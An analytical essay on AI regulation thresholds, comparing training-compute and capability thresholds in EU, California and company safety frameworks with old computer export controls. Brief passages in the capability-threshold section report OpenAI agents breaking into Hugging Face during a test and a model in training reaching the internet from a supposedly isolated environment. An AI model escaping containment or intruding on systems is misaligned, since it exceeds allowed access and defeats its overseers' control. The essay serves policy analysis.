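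If the trends continue, about 165 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 per cent confidence interval 103 to 306), and about 81 with more than 10^26 (45 to 148). These projections are extrapolated from a database of known models, and may be wrong if it records some kinds of model better than others. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run is much steadier, at a median of 14 to 16, so a threshold tied to that run would keep the regulator's workload roughly constant.

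Progress also brings smaller developers above the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite research that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $1 million in 2030, which many universities and start-ups could afford. The European rules would then apply to those that trained such models, unless the Commission raised the threshold or accepted each developer's arguments for an exemption. California's revenue condition avoids most of this problem.

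### The same ability needs less training compute

Algorithmic progress also erodes a threshold in the opposite direction, by gradually making it too high to catch models with the ability it once marked. Researchers keep finding better training methods, model designs and ways of selecting data, so a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations.

How fast this happens is uncertain. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Epoch AI researchers, gives a range of 5 to 14 months for language models. A tenfold reduction takes 3.3 halvings, which gives the time before the ability of a 10^26 model is within reach of a 10^25 model:

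| Compute needed for the same ability halves every | From 10^26 to 10^25 takes |
| --- | --- |
| 14 months | 47 months |
| 9 months | 30 months |
| 5 months | 17 months |

Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations in February 2025 had an ability that worried regulators. New models with the same ability would fall below California's threshold almost immediately, as soon as a developer could train one with 9 × 10^25 operations. They would fall below the EU's threshold between the summer of 2026 and the start of 2029.

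These estimates mostly describe models from before 2024, and progress may have sped up since. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, which would make the wait 20 months. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, provides a rough check. It was better than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on most published tests, yet outside estimates put its training compute at about 3 × 10^24 operations, a seventh of GPT-4's. That implies that the compute needed halved at least every eight months. The comparison can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, but a regulator who cares about the resulting capability doesn't need that distinction.

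The two kinds of erosion call for opposite corrections. To keep covering models of the same ability, regulators would have to lower the threshold, which would add more small developers to the many already above it. Raising it would keep the number of developers manageable but exempt models that officials once thought worth checking. Heim and Koessler call this a possible dilemma, but note that regulators may not need to lower the threshold if society learns to cope with models of a given ability or finds that they help defenders more than attackers.

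### What the count leaves out

A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method known as distillation. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes a student model that is nearly as capable as its teacher, although its own training stays below 10^25 operations. A recital to the EU AI Act says that developers should count the operations used to generate synthetic training data, but these add very little to the total. If the teacher took 10^26 operations to train and uses 10^12 for each token, it can generate ten billion tokens of training text with 10^22 operations, one ten-thousandth of what its own training took. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to close this gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost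 more than $5 million.

Reinforcement learning raises the question of which training to count. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text. They can then have it attempt many problems and adjust its weights to favour whatever led to correct answers. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because in 2024 later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also thought it impractical to recount the compute for every modified version.

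That advice was soon out of date. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about as much computing used for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so a count of pretraining alone would have missed about half the total. The definitions used by the EU, California and entry 4E091 had all included later training.

Even a count of all the compute used in training can understate how much reinforcement learning improves a model. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, cost about $294,000, while V3's main training run cost about $5.6 million. R1 solved about 80 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had no such reasoning training, solved about 37 per cent, although outside estimates put its training compute above 10^26 operations, at least thirty times as much as R1's.

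Third, a training count omits the computing done when a model is used. A model that uses 10^12 operations per token needs 5 × 10^14 for a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise fail. Its user can also ask for many answers and keep the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this extra computing, along with distillation and cheap fine-tuning, among the ways a model can become more dangerous without any change in the figure that regulators see.

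### A first filter or a poor stand-in for risk?

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute lowers a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean more capabilities, and more capabilities usually mean more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They therefore defend the threshold only as a way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. The precautions a developer must take then depend on tests of the model.

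Training compute is a practical basis for a threshold. Developers can estimate it before training starts, because they budget for large runs in advance, whereas they can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A cloud company can check the figure from its own records without seeing the developer's data or designs. And because training compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms.

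*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that the quality of the proxy matters less when the rule requires little of developers. If developers only have to register models above a threshold, a mistake creates some paperwork, and the government learns more about the leading models. The paper calls for much more care with rules that restrict how people may use a model.

Hooker objects that the link between training compute and risk is uncertain and changing too fast for any fixed threshold. Models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations produce toxic output and leak private data, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly do arithmetic until their training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their scores jumped. Hooker concludes from such surprises that nobody knows where to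 set the threshold, while defenders of thresholds see them as the reason to test every very large model. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the second supports only a threshold that leads to tests.

Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks. The essay shows small models beating much larger ones on a public leaderboard, but it measures size by number of weights rather than training compute. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many weights as Llama 3 8B, which beat it. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token of training text, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama about 7 × 10^23, a gap of only about fivefold. Better methods and data still explain the result, but a fivefold gain in the seven months between the two releases would be unusually fast algorithmic progress.

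Evidence since 2024 has weakened the case for compute thresholds more than the case against them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary from the GPT-4 period, relied on the fact that the most advanced language models had always been those with the most training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released a few months earlier. R1, one of the strongest models in the world at mathematics in January 2025, was below every general threshold in the table. Heim and Koessler had thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model catch up with others pretrained on orders of magnitude more compute, but R1 did so in mathematics.

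The narrower claim, that training compute is useful as a first filter, has held up better. Nobody has proposed another measure that regulators can know before training and check from outside. The filter also doesn't have to catch every model if there is a second way to cover those it misses, as there is in the EU. It now mainly misses developers who follow the leaders a year or two later at a tenth of the cost, often publishing their weights. That gap matters less to a regulator worried about the first appearance of a dangerous ability than to one worried about its spread.

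### How far the comparison with MTOPS goes

MTOPS and training compute share a basic weakness because both count operations and ignore how well people use them. Tuning a program could double its speed on a 1990s computer without changing the computer's rating, and reasoning training greatly improved V3 for about 5 per cent more money. Both measures also rank some products in the wrong order. Any training compute threshold low enough to cover R1 would also cover dozens of weaker models, just as no MTOPS threshold could control the best vector supercomputers without also controlling office servers.

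Designing below the threshold is probably less of a problem for AI models than for chips. Developers already have a strong reason to economise on training compute because it is expensive, though Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give them one more. A developer who cuts compute without finding a better method also gets a worse model, whereas Nvidia gave up much less when it slowed the links in the H800. The incentive is strongest for a developer just above the threshold, who could avoid the European evaluations by stopping training a little early.

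An American computer maker that applied for an export licence could lose the sale to a foreign rival or a second-hand dealer. The EU duties give foreign developers no such advantage, because they apply to any company that offers its model in the EU. EU officials also have fewer cases to handle. The United States approved thousands of computer exports to Tier 3 countries in less than two years, while the highest forecast for the EU threshold is about 300 models in total by the end of 2028. However, each model takes far more work to evaluate than a computer sale did.

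The MTOPS threshold and the EU's 10^25 threshold differ most in the consequences of a mistake. When the MTOPS threshold was too low, a firm might lose a sale, and when it was too high, a weapons laboratory might get a computer that nobody could recall. A European developer wrongly caught by the 10^25 threshold has to run tests and write reports, and can ask the Commission to release it from these duties. Heim and Koessler propose that, in general, crude measures should trigger only light, reversible duties, and that heavier restrictions should depend on more precise measures. Entry 4E091 was inconsistent with this principle because it used training compute alone to trigger a worldwide licence requirement, with a presumption of denial for most of the world.

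## Do thresholds set on what an AI model can do last longer?

A capability threshold applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, regardless of how much computing went into training it. AI companies use these thresholds in voluntary policies that link each one to safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

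### Two definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft, and must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

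A model is Critical if, given the right tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The framework lists no safeguards for this threshold, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified some.

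The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. The normal rate is what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and progress must also be double the fastest rate it has sustained without that help. If a normal year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing, doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase.

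At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats from employees and AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, systematically test its models' goals and behaviour, and write risk reports for at least one outside expert to review.

### Why they should age better

A capability threshold is based on the danger itself, so it does not erode when training needs less compute. DeepSeek's R1 fell below every general training compute threshold, but a capability threshold would apply to it as soon as it passed the relevant tests, however little compute its training had used. The missile thresholds of 1987 were also based on the danger, which is partly why they lasted.

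The disadvantage of capability thresholds is that testing has to wait for the finished model. OpenAI also treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to get results from it. A model below the threshold at release could be above it a year later without any change to its weights.

### What happened when models crossed them

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its coming model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

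Models were always going to cross these thresholds, and a crossing doesn't show that a threshold has eroded if the promised safeguards follow. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, noted that it did not specify the response to Critical models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. The September announcement set out safeguards for Critical models but still linked to the April 2025 framework.

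OpenAI also slowed development, pausing some training for two weeks and delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the early evidence about Astra and to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, according to Constantin.

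These measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September a model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which cites OpenAI's 18 November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI has also built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models' behaviour, its safeguards and its monitoring.

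On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had helped write working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI's response to the Critical rating thus works more like an export licence than a ban, with the company choosing the buyers.

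Anthropic's research threshold followed in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy lets the company act on a forecast. But the filing doesn't give the forecast, so outsiders can't check it.

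Some of the planned safeguards were already in place. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards. The goal was for the system to match everything found by the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. At the end of November the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

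Both companies therefore did a good deal of what they had promised, and each decided for itself whether it had done enough.

### Tests run out of hard tasks

A capability threshold depends on tests that a dangerous model passes and a safe one fails. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

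Longer tasks would help only for a while. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a set of tasks ten times as long would last about 13 months. The longest of those tasks would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks, and METR would need people to do the tasks to time them.

Once a model passes every available test, the company can no longer show that it is below a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold the company used at the time, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

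Measuring the pace of progress instead has not ended the uncertainty. In August Anthropic reported that leading indicators showed its progress speeding up by less than a factor of two, and it was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speedup. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this, as Zinner recounts. Such evidence also arrives late, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is complete. CTP, the old computer measure, had many faults, but officials could use it to rate a machine of any speed.

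### Tests turn out to be flawed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with automatic tests that check whether a model's solution works. OpenAI released it in 2024, partly to track how well models could act on their own, one of the risks in the first version of its framework.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in the set that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If those 82 cannot be solved honestly, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Because faulty tests lower scores and earlier exposure raises them, nobody can tell from a score of 80 per cent whether a model is above or below a threshold. OpenAI concluded that the set had lost its value as a measure of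 coding ability, and the research group Epoch AI has since rated it "Flawed".

CTP was a flawed measure of computers in a similar way. Officials took more than ten years to replace it, whereas OpenAI gave up its benchmark in less than two years.

### Developers rewrite their commitments

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Until February 2026 it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, which meant pausing if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. The company now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

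Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

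That condition will seldom hold. Amodei himself says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Any of them could use the same argument to keep going, which would lead to the race the policy describes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the change among the complaints of the campaigner Nathan Calvin, who says the company abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, and more than 1,000 people have signed it, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

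GovAI is more favourable. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep, and that the effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies react. The delay announced in November is some evidence for this view, because the published policy does not appear to have required it.

On 10 February Anthropic was struggling to rule out that it had met its research threshold, which concerned models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later the rewritten policy replaced that threshold with the much higher one that the company met in November. It also moved the duty to explain the danger from models with harmful goals to a separate threshold, for AI systems that people rely on heavily in sensitive work. In July Anthropic conceded in the policy that it "may be sensible to add earlier,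 and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds".

OpenAI has removed thresholds too. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion under its framework, arguing that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed a society-wide response. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the earlier Critical threshold had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

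When the United States loosened the missile threshold for drones, it likewise kept the definition and changed the consequences of crossing it. A company can make such a change more easily than a government because it needs only its own board's approval.

### The moving baseline

Companies often define a dangerous capability by comparison, asking how much a model adds to what people could do without it. The answer depends on which tools the comparison includes. Take an imaginary threshold that a model crosses if it at least doubles the share of novices who complete a dangerous laboratory task:

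| Tools available | Novices who succeed | Compared with 2021 tools | Compared with the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 tools, no AI model | 5% | | |
| Model A | 9% | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Model B | 16% | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Model C | 29% | 5.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Model D | 52% | 10.4 times | 1.8 times |

If testers compare each model with the best one already available, none crosses the threshold, although the share of successful novices rises more than tenfold. If they always compare with the tools of 2021, Model B and every later model cross it.

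Both companies have noticed the problem and measure some capabilities against a fixed past baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and its threshold for self-improvement uses the output of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023.

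Its research threshold is less likely to last. An earlier version referred to the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, but the July version names no years and uses the pace of progress without significant help from AI as its comparison. The more research AI does, the harder it will be to know what that pace would have been.

A fixed baseline becomes difficult to test, because the comparison group must work without the AI help that is now built into ordinary search engines. A fixed baseline can also restrict a model that adds nothing to what anyone can download. OpenAI's framework therefore lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the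 competitor. Anthropic may use a similar argument to justify going ahead, but its board and the independent trust that helps oversee the company must approve if the argument plays a major role.

Relaxing safeguards because another AI company has released a model is the counterpart of foreign availability in export control. It has the same circularity that was a problem for the computer thresholds, because each company's release can become a reason for the next to relax its safeguards.

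## How can a threshold be kept current?

Governments have tried to keep thresholds current by reviewing them on a schedule, letting officials change them without a new law, and adding other tests for products that fall below them. Some researchers want thresholds that move automatically with the best products.

### Reviews on a schedule

A scheduled review makes officials look at a threshold on a set date, even if no one has complained about it. The Clinton administration promised to review its computer thresholds every six months, and the Biden administration expected to update its chip rules every year. Neither was legally required. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that it encourages its experts and industry advisers to take "a fresh look" at controls regularly, whatever their original purpose.

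The chip updates of October 2023 and December 2024 came roughly on schedule, but the second still did not stop sales of Nvidia's H20. A yearly schedule also lets chip makers estimate how long a redesigned product will remain legal to export.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour training compute over capability tests, which need a finished model.

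The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then adopt, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New California laws normally take effect the following January, so a recommendation made in January 2027 could not change the threshold before January 2028 unless lawmakers treated it as urgent. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, 19 months before January 2028. If the training compute of leading models keeps growing fourfold a year, it will grow about ninefold in those 19 months.

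*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends two reviews a year. Each would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much algorithmic improvements have reduced the compute needed. The last is hard to measure because researchers would have to train models with and without each improvement, which most of them can't afford. The study suggests that regulators pay for such experiments. It also notes that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

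### Letting officials change the threshold

A legislature can save time by letting officials change the threshold themselves. California considered this twice. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model every year by regulation, according to the California Legislature's summary. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power, but lawmakers replaced it with the yearly report when they narrowed the bill to meet objections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

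*Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change the details of a law. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power, or formally proposed to, by December 2026. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on an update. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged it to act and tens of models were about to pass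 the threshold. The EU amended the AI Act itself in July 2026, but the rules for general-purpose models continued to apply as planned, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

Part of the difficulty may be that progress gives reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. France and Germany also wanted it raised, but to ease the burden on their own companies. If the Commission raised the threshold now, it would have trouble proving that it had acted on the researchers' advice rather than to please the companies.

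The Commission can change the threshold's value and add benchmarks, but the legal presumption would still depend on operations used in training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives the EU some credit for its updating mechanisms but doubts that the threshold can capture where reasoning models get their abilities, unless officials interpret compute used "for training" quite broadly. American officials had the same problem with MTOPS.

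### Tying the threshold to the frontier

An indexed threshold moves without a decision by anyone. The simplest version is a share of the largest training run:

Threshold = share × training compute of the largest known model

Erben and colleagues suggest a share of one tenth. Suppose the largest run uses 4 × 10^26 operations and the largest run grows fourfold a year:

| | Largest run | Threshold | A model trained with 10^26 |
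| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | above the threshold |
| One year later | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | below it |
| Two years later | 6.4 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^26 | below it |

At this rate, even the largest model in the world falls below the threshold 20 months after its release.

A single unusual run can distort the formula. If one company trained a model with 4 × 10^27 operations while its rivals were still at 3 × 10^26, the threshold would jump to 4 × 10^26 and no longer cover any of the rivals' models. The study therefore suggests basing the threshold on the trend across leading models. A regulator could also cover a fixed number of models, and the study suggests about the 10 to 20 most advanced. One enormous run would then push only one other model off the list. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would make the list, because that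 depends on what competitors do, and most of them keep their training compute secret.

The more basic objection is that a model may not become less dangerous as newer models surpass it. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is no safer after a rival company trains a bigger one. The study distinguishes between two aims regulators might have, learning what is "coming down the pipeline" and covering every model with a given ability. An indexed threshold serves only the first. It makes sense for deciding which models officials should test first, but much less sense for deciding which models a company must protect from theft, because a formula would end that duty without anyone checking whether the model had become harmless. A sliding scale for chips has the same weakness.

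The disagreement also affects which thresholds count as outdated. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo, who advises companies on China, complains that the October 2022 rules treated chips made on 16- and 14-nanometre processes as advanced when leading factories had already reached 7 and 5 nanometres. Triolo is right if the threshold was meant to mark the frontier, but the age of the process is irrelevant if the aim was to keep Chinese factories from making chips good enough for modern weapons.

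### Reaching products below the threshold

Designing a product to fall below a threshold is harder when the rule measures several properties, because the maker has to give up more. The 2023 chip rule measured total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and added a lower band of chips that required notice before export. Nvidia's H20 still fell below all of these limits.

Adding more tests has limits. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) calls the problem of separating data-centre chips from consumer chips "to some extent intractable". It also notes that developers can train specialised models, such as those that predict protein sequences, on tens or hundreds of controlled chips, or fairly cheaply on gaming chips. No parameter could prevent such training unless it also covered gaming chips.

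Officials can also restrict a single product by sending its maker what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, as they did to stop the H20. Such a letter can cover a particular product, use or buyer. The letters of April 2025 went to Intel as well as Nvidia and AMD, according to Triolo. A letter takes effect as soon as the company receives it, so buyers have no time to stock up. But it binds only that company, and the public may learn of it only if the company tells its shareholders. Chip makers cannot plan around a rule they cannot read. That is the letter's purpose when they are designing chips to stay below a threshold, but it also makes planning harder for companies that are not doing so.

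The EU has a more formal equivalent, since the Commission can include models below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The Act's criteria include the type of data a model handles, with biological sequences listed as an example. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model counts as "general-purpose". If it did, it could cover a specialised model without lowering the threshold for chatbots.

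### Controls that expire

A threshold with an expiry date lapses unless officials justify it again, so it cannot stay in force just because nobody has changed it.

The United States has used this for new technologies that no regime controls yet. Since 2012, the Commerce Department has been able to put such a technology in a temporary category for one year. It can renew the control for two more years if it has asked the relevant regime to adopt it, and beyond that only if a senior official finds a national security or foreign policy reason. In January 2020 it used the category for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, and it renewed the control in 2021 and 2022. The deadline forces officials to seek foreign partners, and a control on software is unlikely to work for long without them.

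The method failed on a larger scale. Congress gave the Export Administration Act of 1979 an expiry date, partly to force itself to debate export controls again. When the Act lapsed in 1994, Congress could not agree on a replacement. Presidents kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year, apart from about nine months in 2000 and 2001, until a permanent law replaced the Act in 2018. All the computer thresholds from 1996 to 2000 therefore began under emergency powers. The yearly renewal was supposed to be a fresh decision but became a formality.

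Expiry dates suit permissions better. The October 2023 chip rule included a temporary general licence that let some companies continue certain exports until the end of 2025 while they adjusted. If nobody had acted, the rule would have become stricter, so companies that wanted more time would have had to make the case for it.

### Revenue tests

California's heaviest duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, so a large firm cannot escape the duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary. An Assembly committee proposed the test, originally at $100 million, to avoid overburdening small startups, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature later raised the threshold to $500 million in response to opponents. A company whose revenue doubles every year takes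 about 28 months to grow from $100 million to $500 million.

Revenue is easy to check, but it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its model. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. It could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and still avoid the duties for large developers. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so the duties can apply to a fast-growing company a year late. A revenue test would be of little use in export controls, because a small firm's chips are as useful to a foreign army as a large firm's.

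### Speed and scrutiny

All the faster methods give people outside the government less chance to object. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the October 2022 chip rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The bureau consulted its industry advisers first, but one company complained that it did not seem ready to explain the rule. The bureau received 43 sets of comments on 78 topics and answered them a year later, when it revised the rule. It agreed that consulting beforehand reduces unintended consequences, but said national security had required it to act quickly.

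The same power can also be used to relax controls quickly. The easier review policy for the H200 took effect the month after President Trump announced it. The 1998 Act's waiting period was meant to prevent such haste, though it also meant some delay in updating thresholds.

Governments have much more reason to act quickly when tightening a threshold than when relaxing one, because advance notice of a restriction lets buyers stockpile. Mistakes are also harder to correct after a relaxation, because a government can lift an unnecessary licence requirement but can't recall chips that have been exported. So it would be reasonable to let officials tighten a threshold immediately and justify it afterwards, while making them publish their reasons and wait, perhaps 60 days, before relaxing one. Exporters would object that this makes every threshold drift towards strictness, and that a sale delayed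 by two months may go to a competitor. These objections have some force for ordinary products with many suppliers, but much less for the best AI chips, which few companies make.

A waiting period is useful only if someone can stop the change, and the 1998 Act's waiting period never stopped a threshold increase. The EU's procedure is stronger because either the Parliament or the Council can reject a delegated act. A waiting period would also have to cover changes in review policy to delay a decision like the one on drones in 2020.

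None of these methods makes a foreign supplier apply the same threshold, though some help officials notice when a control has stopped working:

| Method | Erosion it answers | Erosion it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled review | technological progress | designing below the threshold between reviews |
| Delegated power to change the threshold | technological progress | progress in ways the parameter does not measure |
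| Indexing to the frontier | progress that makes products above the threshold ordinary | progress that gives older or cheaper products dangerous abilities |
| Several parameters, with a notice band | designing below the threshold | progress in a property that no parameter covers |
| "Is informed" letters and individual designation | designing below the threshold | foreign availability |
| Expiry date | foreign availability, if renewal requires evidence that the control works | reinterpretation between renewals |
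| Revenue test | progress that brings small developers above the threshold | progress that lets small developers build dangerous models |
| Waiting period before relaxation | hasty increases in the threshold | reinterpretation, unless the wait covers review policy |
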